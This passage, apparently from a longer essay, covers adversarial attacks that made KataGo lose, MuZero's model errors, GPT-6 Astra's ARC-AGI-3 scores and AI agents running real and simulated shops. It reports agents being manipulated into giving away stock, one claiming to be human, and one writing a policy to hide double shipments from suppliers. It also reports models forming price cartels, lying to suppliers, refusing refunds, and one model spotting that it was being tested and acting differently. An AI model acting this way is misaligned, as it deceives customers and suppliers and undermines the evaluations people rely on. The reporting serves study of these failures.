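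The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained a second adversary, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for clearly superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the last move.

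The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned the strategy without computer help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the strategy against several other strong Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a Transformer instead of a convolutional network. The table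 shows how often adversaries won with the ring strategy.

| Go program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with further training of this kind, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
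| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the version from the repeated contest when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then be unable to recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

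The Transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never learn to judge unusual positions.

This would also explain why more search helps so little. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over many positions cancels out the network's errors. But if the network errs in the same direction on almost every position that contains a large ring, averaging cannot remove those errors.

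### MuZero's errors on unfamiliar policies

He and colleagues found a related weakness in MuZero. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions would really have earned.

The predictions were very accurate one step ahead but worse over longer sequences and for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search will not find a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value.

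To test the model on its own, He and colleagues removed the network's suggestions, so that the search considered all actions equally, and replaced the network's estimates of future reward with random play inside the model. The search then worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, planning again improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Besides saving time, the suggestions therefore keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

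The three games were fairly simple and the test was harsher than MuZero's normal operation, so the result does not show that MuZero's model of Go has the same weakness.

### How planning finds a model's mistakes

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example in which an agent makes a series of choices between two actions. Suppose there are 20 choices and the agent chooses at random during training. Choosing the first action all 20 times has a 25% chance of a reward, and every other sequence has a 50% chance. The model predicts 75% for the first sequence and is right about the others. Training produces that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the mistake hardly affects the average loss. But a planner that relies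 on the model will choose that sequence every time.

Suwandi's main theorem covers an agent that may face many tasks. It limits the total squared difference, in any one task, between the network's predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian mixture:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;0.69\,\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}$$

Here w is the task's share of the training data and η is the network's average extra log loss per training episode. κ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the training policy, the behaviour that produced the training data. If κ is 100, the agent reaches some combination of history and action 100 times as often as the training policy did. Li and Teng's bound for pure prediction also grows as tasks become rarer, but it has no κ because a pure predictor does not influence the data it receives.

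A simple example shows how the two kinds of rarity multiply. One training episode in 1,000 comes from a rare task, which the agent can recognise from its first observation. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which wins 50% of the time, and a risky one, which wins only 10% of the time in this task. The training policy took the risky action once in 100 episodes, so training included the risky action in the rare task only once in 100,000 episodes. The network wrongly predicts a 90% chance of winning with the risky action in the rare task, and all its other predictions are correct.

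The mistake adds about 2.5 bits of log loss when it occurs, but only 0.000025 bits per episode on average. The theorem limits the squared error to 1.76, and the actual error is 1.28. The planner compares the risky action's predicted 90% chance of winning with 50% for the alternative, so it takes the risky action every time it meets the rare task. A situation that arose once in 100,000 training episodes now arises in every episode of that task, and the agent's chance of winning there falls from 50% to 10%. Averaged over all tasks, the fall is only 0.04 percentage points, so an average test score would hardly reveal the problem.

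More tasks cannot make up for a training policy that hardly ever tries certain actions. Ten times as many episodes of the rare task would cut the combined factor from 100,000 to 10,000, while taking the risky action in half of the original episodes would cut it to 2,000.

The two factors do not always multiply. If nothing the agent sees before the predictions in question helps it recognise the task, only the rarity of the action matters, and the factor in this example is 100. But Suwandi proved that the full product is unavoidable, up to a constant, for infinitely many computable environments within a single universal mixture.

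A model's predictions can also be too pessimistic. In another of Suwandi's examples, the training policy always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time. The model gives an untried action a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 90%. The model still achieves the lowest possible loss on the training data, but the planner never discovers the better action.

One remedy is to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. MuZero's action probabilities have this effect, and Dreamer 4 penalises the agent for moving too far from the actions in its recordings. This is a disadvantage when a better policy requires unfamiliar actions.

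### How far the theorem explains the Go results

The Go results fit the general pattern. Self-play rarely produced large rings, so KataGo had little training on the positions the adversary led it into. Playing an opponent that builds its whole game around such positions is a rare task, and the moves KataGo made to form the ring are rare actions.

But the theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns errors in predicting how the environment will respond. KataGo has the exact rules, so it can correctly compute the board after any move. Its error lies in evaluating who is winning, and Suwandi states that the bounds do not cover errors in a learned evaluator. KataGo does predict one part of its environment badly, the opponent's replies, because it assumes that the opponent plays as it does. But a complete search using only the rules would find the right move without predicting those replies.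 Go is too large for such a search, so KataGo needs a learned evaluator.

MuZero is a closer match because it learns how its environment responds. Even so, He and colleagues did not measure the quantities in the theorem, and Suwandi does not claim that the theorem explains the behaviour of any trained network.

### Universal agents without a full search

An ideal agent does not have to search through a model of its environment. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions as well as the environment's responses. At each step it takes the action that would bring the most reward if it then behaved as predicted. It still needs a model of the environment, but it does not have to search for the best action at every future step. Catt and colleagues proved that it performs as well as AIXI in the long run under certain assumptions, and Kim and Lee later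 proved a slightly weaker result without the most restrictive assumption.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts total future reward without any model of the environment. This total is known only later, so the agent has to learn from old records. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, the agent must wait about 459 steps to see the rewards that carry 99% of the total weight.

AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that its own behaviour produces. Kim and Lee proved that, unlike AIXI, AIQI may not learn to act well after a history produced by another policy. Coverage therefore remains a problem without a model, because an agent still has little evidence about actions it rarely takes.

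Planning can make learning much more effective. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man that estimated the value of each action directly, without searching. It learned more slowly than the full version and reached a much lower final score.

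## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, learned dozens of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how quickly a player can learn something new. It used a single network whose weights stayed fixed, and it usually needed fewer actions than people did. MuZero, by contrast, needed a separate network and at least 200 million frames of play for each Atari game. Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes.

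### Games without instructions

François Chollet created the first ARC benchmark in 2019. It used static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, which consists of 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition.

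On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Completing a level leads to a harder one that combines what the player learned in earlier levels. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

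The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and shapes have an inside and an outside.

To keep the games different from one another, the foundation compared the lengths of the programs that solve them. For example, if two games each need a 1,000-character program, but a single 1,000-character program could solve both, the games are too similar. This applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two things that share a structure have a short joint description.

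### How the score works

For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline h by the model's number of actions a, and squares the result:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a model that also takes 10 scores 100% on that level, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation's report prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's text and the ARC Prize scoring guide both give a maximum of 1.15.

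Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first to 5 for the last. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0)/15, or about 37%. Without completing level 5, it could score at most 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

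Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The foundation stops the model on any level where it has taken five times the human median number of actions. A level completed at that limit would score only 4%.

### What 100% means

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each candidate, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it.

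The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games depends on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

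The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at launch in March 2026, the second-best human player set the baseline for each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch on April 14 to the median player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize had found at least one level in which a lucky early choice could produce a baseline that careful play could not match. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that one slow level would not pull an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they cannot explain the large rises that followed.

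In *momom2's shortform*, an online critic called the contrast between "100%" for people and "below 1%" for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The critic argued that the baselines are noisy and that squaring makes the score informative only near human level. Someone who takes one and a half times as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 44%. The critic estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80%, and OpenAI later put the average human tester at 48%.

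The foundation uses squaring to penalise brute force, since a model that tries everything should not earn much credit for eventually finding the answer. This is reasonable, but it means a score of 40% may be close to ordinary human performance. This criticism matters much less for scores near 100%.

Part of the early difficulty may also have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, since an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one game with specially built software. But that software let Opus analyse the grids with Python, which could have made up for poor perception.

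### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that gives a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The best scores since July come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
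|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many other recent models still do badly. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. In the annual competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

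ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares action counts directly, without the squared formula. With the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could solve the games to need more exploration than people.

### How Astra learned the rules

Models from the spring often identified what a key did without determining how to use it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two models that scored below 0.5%. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then pour. In another game, GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

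Clearing a level could also reinforce a model's mistake about the rules. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets until its run ended.

A model that finds a correct general rule can clear a level in far fewer actions. In the game ar25, two objects move as mirror images of each other. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 worked this out by the fifth frame and cleared the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 never stated the rule and took 136 actions.

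Astra wrote such rules down in a compact notation of its own. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it would lengthen the mechanism of colour 8 and then shorten the one of colour 10. Other notes listed each control's grid coordinates, or recorded the turn number and the player's position and direction. With notes like these, Astra could work out the result of several moves before making any of them.

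Claude Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes denser and more precise than those of other models.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. A second program compared the first program's predictions with what happened in the game. AIXI also tests programs against its history, but it weighs every program that fits, whereas Astra built a few and repaired them when they failed. The human testers had no such tools, so the results are not comparable with theirs.

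A harness can also require models to work this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against the recorded moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% in the official harness. This is weaker evidence than Astra's score, because the public games are easier and their solutions are available. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

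### What the two harnesses show about memory

OpenAI had found a problem with the official harness in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames would fit within that limit.

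OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter instead uses OpenAI's own features to preserve reasoning and compact history. The table shows Astra's score and the cost of the run, to the nearest $100, at each reasoning setting.

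| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

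With good memory, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Most surprisingly, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off (bottom row), when the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a better record of the game, but we can't tell from these scores because the adapter turns on both features together.

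The 99.9% score belongs to Astra and its memory together, not to the model alone. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only half right to credit the harness for the higher score, because the adapter does not change Astra's weights and its features are general ones for managing long conversations.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. The foundation's early tests show why this distinction matters. Researchers at Duke University designed software around three public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, raised Astra's score to almost 100% across 55 non-public games.

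AIXI's formula uses the complete history at every step. An agent that forgets its experiments has to repeat them, however well it reasons. The human testers also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which is still useful. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to pass with the standard harness too.

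Good written notes can help a much smaller system score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The entry tested ideas with short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

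In all these systems, what the model learns about a game lasts only as long as its context and notes do, so the results do not show whether it could keep learning for weeks.

### What the runs cost

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. Astra therefore cost roughly ten times as much, and the true ratio may be lower because the semi-private games are harder for people.

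Most of a tester's pay covers their time. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. By that measure, Astra cost several hundred thousand times as much.

Astra also cost less to run with the adapter at every setting, because it did not have to reinterpret the game on each turn. In games that it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

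None of these costs affects the score, which measures how much experience a system uses, not how much computation. A system could therefore get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still be too expensive for most uses. AIXI's definition also leaves out computation.

### How close the test is to the ideal

ARC-AGI-3 measures something at which AIXI is optimal by definition. Suppose an agent loses one point of reward for every action it takes until it finishes the game. AIXI would then choose the actions that minimise the expected length of the game under its prior. It would experiment only when it expected the information to save more moves than the experiment used, and a good player of ARC-AGI-3 has to make the same trade-off.

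ARC-AGI-3 covers a much narrower range of environments than the Legg-Hutter score. People designed every game, and the foundation rejected those that almost nobody could solve. This favours players who share human ideas about objects and space, which Astra had learned in training and a newly started AIXI would lack.

The games are also deterministic, so one clean experiment can establish a rule. In the Tiger game, by contrast, listening sometimes gave the wrong result, so MC-AIXI-CTW had to listen repeatedly. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed goal and a definite end. Players can restart a level, so a mistake uses up some actions but does no lasting harm.

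Keeping the games hidden does not guarantee that the task is new to a model. The foundation believes that developers' models had seen a lot of data resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although its instructions did not mention the colours. The foundation made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare a model for them, but a developer could still train a model on very many invented games.

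### Has general intelligence arrived?

Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or named a test that would settle whether it had arrived.

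ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. The two would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks differ greatly, so it is harder to pass by preparing for one kind of problem, although somebody still has to choose them.

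The AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, including Alan Turing's imitation game and tests of making coffee and doing ordinary jobs. The society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities. One of the tests, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, measures how well an agent adapts across automatically generated environments. It comes closer to the Legg-Hutter score than a fixed set of games does.

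The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. That September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Astra's own results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

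Some of the disagreement is about the word "general". In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from ability. Unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, the first large language models were general, though not very capable. On this view, AGI arrived years before Astra. This usage fits the Legg-Hutter score, which depends more on breadth than on skill at a single task.

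Joscha Bach, another researcher quoted by Musser, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. His objection is about how a model is trained, while ARC-AGI-3 tests the finished model. Astra can learn a new game from less experience than most people need, but training it took far more text than any person could read.

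## AI agents running a shop: learning over weeks and months

AIXI revises its beliefs after every observation. Most deployed AI models cannot do this because their weights stay fixed after training. They adapt only through in-context learning and the notes they keep. They lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills.

Running a shop is a good test of long-term learning, because a mistake about a supplier or a season may not show for months. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, some real and some simulated. By November 2026, the best model had turned $500 into more than $16,000 in a simulated year, but agents have done much worse with real customers.

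### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets on top of it and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. The programmer Simon Willison lists its tools in *Project Vend*, which included web search, a way to talk to customers and a place to keep notes.

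Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a more successful phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. People still stacked the shelves and resolved Claudius's problems with customers.

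One of the most effective changes in the second phase was a procedure requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. In the first phase, it had answered with low prices and optimistic delivery times. Under the new procedure, prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, but its staff, not Claudius, learned from the first phase and wrote the rule.

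Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite Cash.

Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had won a vote, and it announced Mihir as the new chief executive. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

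### A simulated year

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, so researchers can repeat the same test with many models. In the first results, reported in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders. Others went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Andon's founders told the Latent Space podcast that Claude once tried to call the FBI over the machine's $2 daily charge.

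Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when a model's context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits were probably not the cause. The evidence rules out a sudden collapse when old messages start to drop out, but not a gradual decline, since a model may use a long context badly before it is full.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and moves goods from storage to the vending machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

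The table shows average final balances, including the initial $500. Most come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), gives the November scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Models, from older to newer | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | $35, $3,887, $9,047, $10,537 |
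| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.5 | $8,018, $10,937, $11,182, $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 5.2 | $5,422, $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | $9,619, $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

Andon Labs' trend line for the best models rises by $822 a month, or almost $10,000 a year. Running the agents has also become cheaper. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra.

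Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, almost four times the best score so far. The estimate is based on what a good strategy could sell per day, not on results from human players, so it shows how much agents could still improve but not how well a typical shopkeeper would do.

A final balance also reflects both what a model learned during the year and what it already knew at the start. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at good prices. This steadiness is an advance on the meltdowns of 2025, but it doesn't show that the models get better at the job. A more direct test would be to run an agent for a second year with its notes from the first, and compare it with a copy that starts without them.

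Prior knowledge can even hurt performance. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 identified the task as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution. The model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things.

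### Fifteen real businesses

The newest models have also run businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that Andon Labs began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but could not send unsolicited sales messages.

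All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better than any of them. The reported figures add up to 12 sales and a total loss of $2,742. Fable's businesses made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing.

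These losses are weak evidence about learning, because 77 hours is very short. A new business usually has to pay for advertising before it finds out what customers want, and a three-day deadline leaves no time to use that knowledge. AIXI would also hold back from exploring here, as it did when it left the unfamiliar button alone because too few cycles remained.

### What notes and records can replace

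An agent that runs a shop for a year produces far more text than fits in its context window. Andon Labs puts a model's output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, after which the harness automatically trims older material. At any moment, the agent can see only about a thousandth of what it has written. It loses the rest unless the information is in a note, an email or a stock record.

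Written memory works well for facts the agent knows it will need, such as a supplier's address or a delivery date, but less well for evidence whose importance becomes clear only later. Suppose an agent sells few cold drinks in January and writes, "Soda sells badly here." In July the note is wrong, but the agent may keep following it. If it had recorded the daily sales and the temperature, it could have worked out that cold weather caused the low sales. AIXI, which never discards its history, would reinterpret January's sales when July's arrived.

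Retrieval solves part of the problem by searching stored records and loading the relevant ones into the context. The agent can keep every sale on file and look up the January figures when it needs them. But it has to start the search itself, and an agent already working on the assumption that soda sells badly has little reason to check. Showing Claudius the cost of each item automatically helped because it could see the cost without first having a reason to question whether the price was too low.

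Models also make mistakes about facts they could have looked up. Andon Labs finds that they misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the number.

Notes can preserve bad habits as well as good ones. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote a policy in its notes of hiding this from suppliers. A person can find such a line and delete it. If the agent had learned this through training, the habit would be spread across the network's weights and much harder to find and remove.

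### Why the agent does not simply train on its experience

The obvious alternative is to train the model every night on that day's events. The first difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers. When they then trained it to add 2, it quickly lost the sums it had learned first.

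A model with a single weight shows why this happens. Suppose an old task needs the weight to be 1 and a new task needs it to be 3. Training on the new task alone moves the weight to 3, and the old task's error grows from 0 to 2. The new data doesn't reveal this error. Large networks usually have enough weights to do both tasks, but training on new data alone does nothing to preserve performance on the old one.

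Mixing old examples with new ones reduces forgetting, as in Li and Teng's calculation for fine-tuning. But an even mixture requires processing one old example for every new one, and someone has to keep the old data. A shop owner usually has no access to the data that trained the model.

A second difficulty, called loss of plasticity, is that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. This is a problem even if the network no longer needs what it learned earlier. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one version, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers, even though the later tasks were no harder. Regularly resetting a small share of little-used units preserved the network's ability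 to learn.

Training during use works in text compression, where some programs update a neural network after every symbol. But a compressor gets the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and it has only one task. A shop agent may find out in June that it lost money in May, but not which of several hundred decisions caused the loss.

Changing a deployed model also carries risks. If Claudius had trained on its own conversations, its training data would have included every trick employees played on it. If each shop's model trained this way, thousands of shops would soon have thousands of different models, and a developer would have to test each updated copy again.

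Even an ordinary new version of a model can behave unexpectedly. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in a competitive version of Vending-Bench. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about 30 times, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. These changes appeared after the developers had fully trained the models and tested them far more than a shop could every night.

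### The big world argument

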